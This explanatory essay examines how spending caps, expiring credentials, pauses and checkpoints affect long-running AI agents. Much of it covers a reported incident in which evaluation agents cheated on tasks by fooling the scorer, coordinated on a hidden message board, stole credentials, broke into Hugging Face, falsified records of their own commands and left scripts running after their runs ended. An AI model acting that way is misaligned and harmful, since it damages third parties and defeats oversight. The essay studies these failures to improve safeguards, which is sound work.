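# What resource budgets and expiring permissions cost AI agents doing long, legitimate work

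## Budgets, expiring permissions and long projects

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Companies now give agents projects that run for hours or days, often with limits attached. A resource budget caps what the agent may consume, and an expiring permission lapses after a set term unless a person or program renews it. These limits are meant to contain the harm a faulty or misdirected agent can do before a person checks on it. But they also apply to an agent that is doing exactly what its owner asked, and long legitimate projects reach them more often than short ones because they use more resources and are more likely to outlast a permission's term.

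### How an agent works through a long task

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. A second program, the scaffold, connects the model to tools. It sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a limit stops it. Agents in laboratory tests also work under limits. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of agents' capabilities kept by the research organisation METR, describes test runs that continue over many steps up to a token and time limit.

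Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. Because the model rereads the record at every step, token use grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens at step 100 and about five million over the first hundred steps. Over two hundred steps, it reads about twenty million. Providers charge less for text the model has recently read, and scaffolds shorten the old parts of the record, so actual bills rise less steeply.

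As the agent works, it writes files and starts processes, such as a test server or a database copy that is still in progress. It also builds up a record of what it tried, including its reasons for choosing one approach over another. Together, these make up the project's working state, which is everything the project needs in order to continue. The agent also holds credentials, the digital keys that let it use other systems. Many credentials are valid only for a set time.

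In an invented example with illustrative figures, a company uses an agent to move its billing system to a new database. The agent costs 20 dollars per hour to run, and the project takes 60 running hours, for a total of 1,200 dollars.

| Stage | Running hours | Cost in dollars | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 10 | 200 | Lists the old database's tables and every program that uses them |
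| Code conversion | 25 | 500 | Rewrites those programs for the new database |
| Rehearsal | 15 | 300 | Runs a billing cycle on a test copy and compares the invoices with the old ones |
| Production switch | 10 | 200 | Moves the live data and connects the billing system to the new database |

Running hours count only the time the agent is working, so a weekend's pause adds none. The flat hourly price is a simplification, since token costs don't build up at a steady rate. Cost is a poor guide to danger here, because mapping and the production switch each cost 200 dollars, but mapping needs only read permission, while the switch needs permission to change live customer records.

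### Kinds of limit

A budget limits how much an agent may consume over a task, measured in tokens, money, time or actions. The choice of unit matters because an agent that waits three hours for a test to finish uses three hours of a time budget but almost none of a token budget.

Budgets also differ in who enforces them. A hard cap is enforced from outside the agent, for example by the scaffold or the company that supplies the model. Once spending reaches the cap, the agent cannot start new work, even if the project is nearly finished. A separate setting determines whether the project then pauses or ends for good. An advisory budget is only a figure in the agent's instructions. The agent can plan around it and should respect it, but nothing happens if it overspends. A company can use both, asking the billing agent to aim for 1,200 dollars and setting a hard cap somewhat higher.

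A hard cap on each run can easily fail to limit the project as a whole. Long work usually proceeds in rounds of planning, carrying out the plan and reviewing the results, and each round may start with its counter at zero. Under a cap of 100 dollars per run, the billing agent could spend its 1,200 dollars in twelve rounds without exceeding the cap, and nothing would prevent it from starting more. A cumulative cap keeps a single counter for all the rounds and for any helper agents that the main agent starts, but somebody has to decide which runs belong to the same project. That is simple when one scaffold starts every run, and much harder when employees and other agents can start their own.

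Permission expiry is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the lapse of a credential or of the mandate, which is the authority to pursue the project at all. Suppose the billing agent's database key is valid for one hour, and the agent's software automatically requests a new one shortly before it lapses. This improves security, because a thief who copies the key can use it for an hour at most, unless the thief can also renew it. But over 60 hours the agent uses 60 keys, and nobody considers at any of the 59 renewals whether the project should go on. Renewals could continue this way for 600 hours, so the key's expiry doesn't limit how long the project runs.

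To limit the project, the company has to give the mandate an end date, and the service that issues the keys has to check that date before each renewal. Without that check, the end date is no more binding than an advisory budget. A key that doesn't renew automatically may also expire in the middle of the production switch, with weeks left on the mandate, leaving the agent authorized to finish but unable to.

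Companies have several ways to support work that needs more than its first allowance. An extension is a budget increase or permission renewal granted on request. Under milestone release, the company pays out the budget in parts, each after a check of a stated result. For example, it might release 200 dollars for the mapping and the next 500 once a reviewer has accepted the map. With reservation, the system sets aside the most a single step could use before that step starts, and afterwards returns whatever the step did not use. With escrow, someone other than the agent holds resources or access for the project until the project meets a condition. For example, the permission to change live customer records could be held until the rehearsal has produced matching invoices.

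### Drexler's bounded services

In writing on AI safety, the idea of fixed resources and a fixed time goes back to Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single powerful agent with its own aims. He proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task that somebody wants done. In a summary of the report, Shah (2019) defines a service as delivering "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler himself writes that competitive systems "must deliver results in bounded times and with bounded resources".

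Drexler contrasts such services with agents whose goals have indefinite scope and duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that, for a wide range of final goals, an intelligent agent would find it useful to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost anything it might do later. Drexler accepts this for goals that reach into the indefinite future, but not for bounded tasks. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating a given sentence. Acquiring more computers for the long term would not help it translate that sentence, and would waste resources.

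A narrow goal is not enough to secure this. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. That goal is very narrow, but it sets no limit on how much the player may use or how long it may take. Budgets and expiry dates supply those limits.

The scheme would also allow agents like the billing agent. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that many useful services, such as self-driving cars, are agents that plan and act in the world but pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals.

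Drexler's bounds differ from a spending cap, though. In the 2019 report, he relies heavily on developers making the system itself thrifty. They optimise it for one task under an objective that penalises resource use, which removes capacity for anything off-task. A hard cap works from outside the system and assumes nothing about how the training went, which makes it attractive when nobody can be sure. Drexler comes closer to the everyday sense of a budget in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he compares AI systems to the operational units of an institution, which carry out bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets. He observes that finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended objective.

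All of this is argument and example rather than experiment, and it doesn't establish how large a budget should be in practice. Drexler claims that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. That seems right for the billing project, which ends when the new database produces correct invoices. But a cap of either 1,200 or 12,000 dollars would bound the project, and somebody has to choose the amount before the agent has found out how tangled the old code is.

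### Work that lasts for days

AI agents are already being used for projects of this length. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used them to rewrite Bun, his widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, over eleven days. Sumner (2026) describes the work in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, but he has a stake in how it is judged, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he used, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. Willison (2026), writing on his weblog, independently checked one part of the account. He searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the names of 563 Rust source files in it, and concluded that the new Bun runs in production on millions of devices. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the rewrite, but not that the rewrite is good.

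The old code was 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to port it to another programming language, Rust. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, and Claude wrote the resulting rules to a file. Agents then examined every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory has to last, and recorded their findings in a second file for other agents to consult. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. About two minutes in, they were interfering with one another's changes because they shared a working copy of the code. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so he settled on running 64 agents at a time, with 16 on each of four copies.

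The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code took about two days and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors then took about twelve hours. That leaves more than eight of the project's eleven days for everything else, mainly getting the program to run and pass its tests. An estimate based on the amount of code to translate would have been far too low.

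The project took eleven days and about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote or fixed code and others looked for faults in it. Sumner spent most of the time reading the output and having Claude adjust the loops. A cap on each workflow would not have limited the total, and an end date set at the start could have been too early. Sumner had planned to spend a week testing whether the model could do the job at all, and he decided to adopt the result only after a few days. A seven-day mandate would have been reasonable for the test, but it would have expired before the port was finished.

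The figure people most often quote for how long agents can work is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent works. METR estimates how long skilled people take over more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. Its newest entry, from 8 May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR gives no more exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

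Those 16 hours are human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. At that ratio, the billing project's 60 running hours would correspond to well over a hundred hours of human work, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its numbers.

The Bun port does not fit on METR's scale either. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Translating 1,448 files with 64 agents leans towards work that can be split this way. The debugging that followed is nearer to METR's own example of a long task, in which each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what came before can understand.

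## What safety the limits buy

A long-running agent can go wrong for days before anyone notices. Budgets and expiring permissions could reduce the harm in four ways. A budget cap could limit the loss from a process that keeps running without making progress. Expiring permissions could shorten the time in which a thief, or an agent whose project is over, can use a credential. Either kind of limit could force a person to look at the project before it continues. Finally, a cumulative cap could restrict what an agent builds up over many rounds of work, which matters if the purpose of its preparations becomes clear only at the end.

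Two incidents help to test these claims. In one, two agents ran in a loop that reportedly cost $47,000. In the other, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### Runaway spending

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team had set no budget or stopping conditions and had no way to monitor costs as they built up, and it found out about the loop when the invoice arrived.

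Ye and Tan take the story from a single article, which T. Kusireddy published on the website Tech Startups in November 2025. They name neither the company nor anyone who saw the bill, so the story is best treated as a plausible anecdote. They did see a similar failure on a small scale in their own experiments, where an agent without limits got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything.

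If the story is accurate, almost any hard cap would have helped. The loop cost about 4,300 dollars a day on average. If spending was steady, a cap of 1,200 dollars, the full price of the invented billing project, would have stopped it after about seven hours. If the agents reread an ever longer record, so that total spending grew with the square of time, the same cap would have stopped it after about 42 hours. In either case the team would have saved more than 45,000 dollars. Ye and Tan compared eight major frameworks for building agents and found that all of them let developers limit the number of rounds and the running time.

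A hard cap bounds the loss only approximately, because providers report a call's full token use only after the call ends. The cap can therefore block the next call but not stop one in progress. If the cap is B and the most expensive single call costs m, the owner can lose almost B + m. With k helper agents mid-call under the same cap, the loss can approach B + k × m. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

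Ye and Tan also measured how much limits save. They gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing and reviewing it. With a cap of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, and regular notices of how much remained, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no token cap or notices and up to six rounds, it used 34,606. The pair solved 52.9 percent of the problems with the limits and 60.0 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the variance they report, no run with the limits came near 50,000 tokens, so the round limit and the notices probably account for the saving. This saving in tokens is not evidence that limits reduce other kinds of harm.

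### Cheap actions and expensive ones

In the 47,000-dollar loop, the harm was the spending itself, so a spending cap is the right safeguard. But most harm an agent can do is not a matter of spending. The billing agent might need only ten seconds to run a command that deletes the live customer records. At 20 dollars an hour, that costs less than six cents, so no budget large enough for the project could prevent it.

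Heavy spending can also be harmless. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, using AI agents to read the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the cost of those agents at about 400,000 dollars, which OpenAI covered with free credits. This useful work cost more than eight times as much as the runaway loop.

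*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, also separates resource limits from safety rules. It defines a budget as a limit on tokens, delay, money or energy, and lists safety and security rules as constraints. It relies on narrow permissions and isolated environments to control what an agent's tools can do.

A risk budget would combine the two ideas by limiting the harm an agent could do before somebody checks on it. The billing agent might be allowed to change 100 live customer records before waiting for a program to compare them with the old ones. This would limit the damage from the deletion that uses few resources, provided the system counts records before the command runs. It is hard to decide how much of the budget an action should use when its harm depends on what follows. For example, reading a password file does no damage until somebody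 uses the password. Qi and colleagues also warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the tens of thousands of agents researchers started, about 1,200 found an improvised message board on a software store that all the sandboxes shared, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, on the same day as METR's account.

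Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to find the solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

These agents had bounded tasks and budgets, much as Drexler recommended. They still gathered credentials and computing access to use within days, because they couldn't complete their tasks without cheating. Drexler wanted training to discourage off-task activity, but OpenAI found that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents that solved a task by probing systems outside the task's scope.

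The budgets didn't contain the attack. OpenAI redacted the budgets' sizes from METR's account, but some were large enough for an agent to run for many days. The agent that founded the main message board handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Other agents sought out those with little budget left and persuaded them to try risky experiments, reasoning that such agents had less to lose. So an agent's cap ended its work, but other agents kept using its findings, and nearing the cap made some agents more willing to take risks for the group.

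A cap on each agent's actions would have had trouble limiting the attack too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Spread over 700 agents, that is about 24 each, and an honest agent could easily take 24 actions in its first hour. The agents also ran code on Hugging Face's own machines and on a cloud machine rented by someone else, so the computing time used there doesn't appear on OpenAI's bill.

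A time limit is more promising. The hours in the table start at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, when the earliest run in METR's records began, and the events come from OpenAI's log.

| Hours after the first run | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 36 | Agents run commands on a third party's cloud machine |
| 61 | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 80 | Agents extract internal data from a Hugging Face server |
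| 91 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines |
| Before 104 | Agents hold administrator-level access to several groups of those machines |

A three-day limit on the whole evaluation would have ended it about eight hours before the agents got any internal data out of Hugging Face. It would still have come too late for the cloud machine, and even a one-day limit would have left the agents most of a day on the internet. The same limit on each agent separately would have done much less, because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and the new agents quickly found the board and joined the work.

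Three days is also a figure chosen with hindsight. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow because it wanted to know the most they could do, and a short limit would have partly defeated that purpose. A short limit also would not have prevented all of the cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours and spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it.

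### Stolen and outdated authority

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied credential. It also removes permissions that are no longer needed. The billing agent, for example, doesn't need permission to change live customer records after the switch is complete. Expiry doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, as early cancellation by the owner does.

The agents got into Hugging Face with exposed credentials. On 10 July, in a public dataset, one of them found 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users and were still valid. If those credentials had expired by then, the agents would have needed another way in. OpenAI doesn't report how long the credentials had been public, so we can't tell from its account whether a one-month limit, for example, would have been short enough.

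Hugging Face's response gives better evidence that cancelling credentials stops agents. After it cut off access on 13 July, METR found that some of the remaining agents noticed their keys no longer worked. One posted a notice to the board that a key was now invalid, and another decided to wait for the service to recover. Hugging Face had noticed the problem and cancelled the access itself, two days after the first data left. Automatic expiry could have had the same effect sooner, but only if the credentials were very short-lived. Once the agents could run commands on one machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines, so credentials valid for a full day could have kept working through the worst of the attack.

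Even very short terms give incomplete protection. The agents collected temporary credentials from machines they had taken over, and anyone who controls such a machine can usually collect the replacements too. Expiry gives no protection against someone who can issue new credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. An end date on the mandate would have stopped them only if they had been unable to access the system that issued the credentials.

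### A forced moment of review

When a budget runs out or a mandate lapses, somebody has to decide whether the project should continue. In the 47,000-dollar loop, that decision would probably have been easy, because anyone who read a few pages of the exchange could have seen that the agents were making no progress. If the agent in the billing project misunderstands the old database, a reviewer who checks the map after ten hours can catch the error before the agent spends 500 dollars converting code based on that misunderstanding. But periodic reviews miss whatever happens between them, including a fast mistake during the production switch.

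OpenAI staff looked at the agents' behaviour several times before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the security evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the store offline, responders found the administrator-level break-in, cancelled the agents' credentials and began fixing the security holes. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

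An expired mandate would have produced one more review like these, except that the agents would have stayed stopped until somebody renewed the permission. After an alert, they keep working unless somebody stops them. That difference would matter when an alert goes unread or nobody feels responsible for it. It would have mattered less on 27 June, when staff did look and judged that the run could continue, because they could have renewed a mandate on the same reasoning. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and they would not have learned this from a renewal form.

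OpenAI staff are now supposed to pause an activity if they get an urgent alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system that will end an evaluation automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond. This is the closest of its remedies to an expiring permission, and none of them caps spending or running time. OpenAI relies mainly on tighter isolation and on other AI models that monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover the planned remedies.

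### Preparations that build up

A reviewer can only judge what is visible at the time. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on OpenAI's software store asking other agents to upload it. Taken alone, the note looks like a resourceful attempt to finish a task, but two months later agents were using the same kind of message to organise the attack. A limit on what agents can do in total might keep preparations for an attack small even if each step looks harmless.

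The amount an agent can divert depends on the slack in the budget. Suppose the billing company sets a cumulative cap of 1,500 dollars on a project that needs 1,200. An agent that does all its assigned work has 300 dollars left for anything else, enough for 15 running hours. An agent that neglects its work can divert more. A cumulative cap is still an improvement on a cap per round, but it can't be used to distinguish preparation for harm from preparation for the job, because honest work also requires the billing agent to collect credentials and copy the database.

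The cap must also cover every agent that contributes. In Ye and Tan's scheme, an agent that delegates work divides its own budget among its helpers, so the shares can never total more than the original budget. They found no violations in 50 trials. But the scheme limits only the helpers that an agent appoints through it. OpenAI had started its agents as separate runs that were supposed to have no information about one another, and they formed a group on their own. Only a cap on the entire evaluation would have applied to their combined work.

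Some preparations take almost no resources to keep, such as a stored credential or a page of notes, which uses no tokens until an agent reads it. On 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store and erased the message board. That was a more drastic step than any spending cap, yet agents had a new board running two days later. The research model behind most of the intrusion had gone through part of its training while the earlier board existed, so it may have kept the habit of looking for messages after they were erased.

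A limit that the agent can alter or evade gives no protection, so the counter has to be out of the agent's reach. The Hugging Face agents gained administrator rights over the store they shared and could have edited any budget counter kept there. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 percent of the agents whose records it examined had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small tests, and OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems use. A cap on deletions that relied on a falsified record would count the wrong commands. Token use is harder to fake because the company running the model can count it directly.

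Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. Some agents left behind scripts that sent information to the message board after the agents' runs had ended. A cap that halts only the model would leave such scripts running, so the system enforcing the cap has to shut down the agent's processes too.

### Measurements of harm prevented

Ye and Tan, OpenAI and METR did not measure how much harm a budget or an expiry date prevents. Ye and Tan counted tokens and task completions. The incident reports describe what happened under one set of limits, and no comparison was run under tighter ones. Two observations from the incident come closest to a measurement, and both concern budgets or running time.

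OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, measured in the tokens a model writes while working out what to do. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually use the message board. Because OpenAI set the budgets, the result is more informative than a comparison of agents that happened to run longer. It supports the idea that smaller budgets reduce this kind of misbehaviour. But joining a message board is much less serious than breaking into a company, and the result doesn't show how much damage a given reduction would have avoided.

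The second came about by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. METR doesn't know the cause but thinks something outside the agents stopped them, since they hadn't discussed running out of budget together. Attacks on Hugging Face then fell sharply, much as they might have after a time limit. However, METR attributes part of the drop to the agents' failure to find anything useful. The agents were also already deep inside Hugging Face's systems when they stopped, and others carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

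## Lost working state after an interruption

When a limit stops a legitimate project, the size of the setback depends on how much of the project's working state survives and how easily an agent can resume the work.

### Termination, pause and transfer

Termination without notice is the most destructive way to stop a project. By default, E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, shuts a sandbox down after 300 seconds. According to Blaxel's *The E2B session limit (and what happens to agent state)*, the sandbox's files, installed software, memory and running processes all disappear. Blaxel competes with E2B and has an interest in making this sound bad, but it acknowledges that developers can have the sandbox pause instead. If a provider shut the billing agent down this way after 30 hours, and the agent had saved nothing elsewhere, the company using it would lose 600 dollars of work.

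A pause stops the agent but keeps its files and record, so at first the project loses only time. A transfer gives the project to a successor, which receives the files and perhaps some notes. The project then loses whatever the first agent had learned but not written down, such as why it rejected the obvious way to convert a table. Starting a new conversation with the same model is a transfer even if nothing else changes, because a language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself.

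A paused agent can lose its work because of its provider's storage rules. On Anthropic's platform, a session is one continuing run of an agent, and it goes idle when the agent is waiting for input. Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that deleting a session permanently destroys its history, its sandbox and the files it produced, although uploaded files and stored credentials survive. Docker automatically removes the saved copy of a paused sandbox after seven days without use, and Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* gives a sandbox a standard life of seven days. If the only manager who can approve more money is away for a fortnight, a pause could therefore lose as much work as a termination. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* lets users extend a running sandbox only up to 24 hours after its creation, so the 60-hour billing project couldn't run there in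 one stretch.

### What a successor has to rediscover

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much effort a takeover requires. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that check each repair. An agent using the model Qwen began each task, and they interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in all.

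At each of 181 points, KC and Budathoki froze the files and gave them to a successor along with the original task. Some successors got nothing else, while others also got the full log of the first agent's actions, a summary in free prose, or a structured note with fixed fields such as the files changed, the last test command and the remaining doubts. Testing all four conditions at every point took 724 runs for each of three successor models. They measured effort in events, counting every model action and every tool result, and in prompt tokens, the text the model had to read. The table gives medians for both.

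| Successor | Record received | Events | Prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Qwen | Full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Files only | 49 | 738,000 | 42.5% |
| Gemma | Full log | 21 | 300,000 | 49.2% |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 33 | 319,000 | 44.2% |
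| Gemma | Structured notes | 39 | 317,000 | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Files only | 175 | 3.94 million | 34.3% |
| Devstral | Full log | 73 | 1.66 million | 49.2% |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 123 | 2.30 million | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 125 | 2.30 million | 44.8% |

Every kind of record saved effort for every model. With summary notes, Qwen's median number of events fell from 99 to 53, and its reading fell by almost two thirds. The share of tasks it solved rose by only five percentage points, which could be due to chance. The full log raised all three models' solve rates by more than chance would easily explain, but summary notes did so only for Devstral, which had solved the fewest tasks without them.

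The gap between medians somewhat overstates the saving. When KC and Budathoki compared each run with the files-only run from the same point, they estimated that summary notes saved Qwen between 28 and 38 percent of events. For Gemma with structured notes, the estimate was between 1 and 18 percent.

A missing record does the most harm after the first agent has run into trouble. When the interruption followed a failed test and a first attempt to fix it, Qwen needed a median of 122 events with only the files, and Devstral needed 191. The successors could see the changed code but not which test had failed or what the change was meant to fix. Devstral solved 6 of these 31 tasks (19.4 percent) from the files alone and 12 (38.7 percent) with either the full log or summary notes.

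At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already solved the task, and the successor only had to avoid spoiling the repair. Results were much worse at the 110 points where the repair was unfinished. With only the files, successors completed 13.6 to 23.6 percent of these, depending on the model. The best record for each model raised the range to 23.6 to 28.2 percent, but Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none. KC and Budathoki read some of the failed runs and found notes that left out an exact test command or an important warning, and successors that relied on a mistaken interpretation instead of checking the code.

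The full log avoids such omissions, but it is long. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the log and about 10,000 with notes, and these were short tasks that would each take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. The log of a 60-hour project could be too long for a model to read at once, so a successor would probably have to rely on notes.

The three models are also small open ones, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, and a stronger model might reconstruct the missing reasons faster. KC and Budathoki compared takeovers only with other takeovers, not with uninterrupted runs, but their figures for the first agents allow a rough comparison. Qwen took a median of 107 events when starting from scratch, Gemma 49 and Devstral 167. When they took over Qwen's unfinished work with only the files, the medians were 99, 49 and 175. So on these tasks, inheriting the files without a record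 seems to have saved almost nothing. The medians cover different sets of runs, though, and many interruptions came early, when there was little finished work to inherit.

In this study, a model wrote the notes from the log after the interruption, in at most 1,600 tokens. A model can therefore write useful notes even when an agent hits a hard cap without warning, as long as the agent's log survives and somebody pays for one more model call. KC and Budathoki left the cost of that call out of their totals.

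### Checkpoints and progress notes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a project at one moment. If the billing agent saves one every two hours, it loses at most two hours of work, or 40 dollars, when it is terminated, and about half that on average. Without checkpoints, a termination in the last hour would cost nearly 1,200 dollars.

A useful checkpoint needs the files and the agent's record from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, saves both after every turn. This is simple to do because it bars the agent from leaving background processes running, a rule that would be awkward for a billing agent with a test server. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves running processes, but it notes that the standard techniques are safe only if a process holds no lasting state outside the sandbox. An open connection to a live database would break that condition.

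Progress notes use fewer resources and cover less. *NORA* (2026), a research agent for geographic data, keeps a small file with the current phase, round, scores and time, along with rules for resuming from it. Without that file, a five-round loop that crashes in round three has to start again from round one. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, instead saves the whole conversation after each turn and feeds it back after a crash. The resume function in Anthropic's software kit proved unreliable, so the researchers used a shortened transcript for agents built with that kit. They also counted the estimated cost of a crashed run as spent, because a crash would otherwise have restored part of the agent's budget.

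Some systems leave the new agent to work out where the old one stopped. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), agents play puzzle games for many hours. A supervising program restarts an agent that crashes or shows no activity for more than 30 minutes. The new agent begins a fresh conversation and is told to reconstruct the situation from the saved files and the state of the game. The program allows ten restarts per game, so a recurring fault can't consume resources forever.

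The newest checkpoint isn't always the right one to resume from. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. Restarting from the newest copy brings the failed edit back. The agent may then repair it and finish successfully, so someone who checks only the result won't notice that it resumed from the wrong place. Zhang and Liu used a small set of file-editing tests with rules they supplied themselves, which showed that the error can occur but not how common it is.

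### Anthropic's session budgets

Anthropic offers a hard cap that pauses an agent instead of terminating it. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes how it works:

1. The developer sets a limit in dollars when creating the session. A session that starts without a limit can't get one later.
2. The platform keeps a running total at public list prices. It counts the model's tokens, web searches at 10 dollars per thousand, and running time at 8 cents an hour.
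3. Before each request to the model, the platform compares the total with the cap. If the total is still below the cap, the request goes ahead and runs to the end, whatever it costs.
4. Once the total reaches the cap, each thread (one of the lines of work that agents in the session pursue in parallel) pauses before its next request. The overshoot is therefore at most one request per thread.
5. The session goes idle with its history and sandbox intact. It still accepts the results of tool calls already in progress, but it rejects new instructions.
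6. When the developer raises or removes the cap, the paused work resumes without any further message.

In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) runs through these steps with an agent researching the market for software-monitoring tools. With a 10-cent cap, the agent paused after about 14 seconds of running time. It had spent 12 cents on 11 tool calls and hadn't started writing its report. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued with its context intact and finished at $1.83. If he had refused the increase, the agent would have spent 12 cents without producing anything a reader could use.

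The overshoot was as large as 20 percent because the cap was tiny. A few cents beyond 1,200 dollars wouldn't matter, though a single request costs more late in a long project than early on. Avilla's run is a demonstration on a short task, with no sign of a long wait before he raised the cap, so it doesn't test what happens to a project that pauses for days.

A session that reaches its cap rejects new instructions, so its owner can't ask the agent to write notes for a successor without first raising the cap. An advisory budget set slightly below the cap could prompt the agent to write them in time. Removing the cap is irreversible, so an owner who needs more budget to finish a project is safer raising the cap by a stated amount.

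### What changes during a pause

Even a perfectly preserved session loses some things during a long wait, including the discount on text the model has recently read. The discount depends on a processed copy of that text, called a cache, which the provider keeps only for a limited time. If the billing agent's record has reached 100,000 tokens and the cache has lapsed, the first request after the pause has to process all of them again at full price. Later requests can use a new cache, so each long pause adds roughly one full reading of the record, which is a small cost unless pauses are frequent.

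Changes in the outside world are harder to deal with. While the billing agent waits for more money, a programmer may add a column to the old database, which makes the agent's map wrong. NORA's example expiry rule treats checkpoints older than 24 hours as out of date. Age is a crude test, because a map can go wrong within an hour or stay correct for months. Comparing the current list of tables with the saved one would be more reliable and would take the agent only a few minutes. Approvals can go out of date too. Zhang and Liu argue that the system should decide whether a checkpoint is fit for use when the agent resumes, rather than rely on an approval given when the checkpoint was saved.

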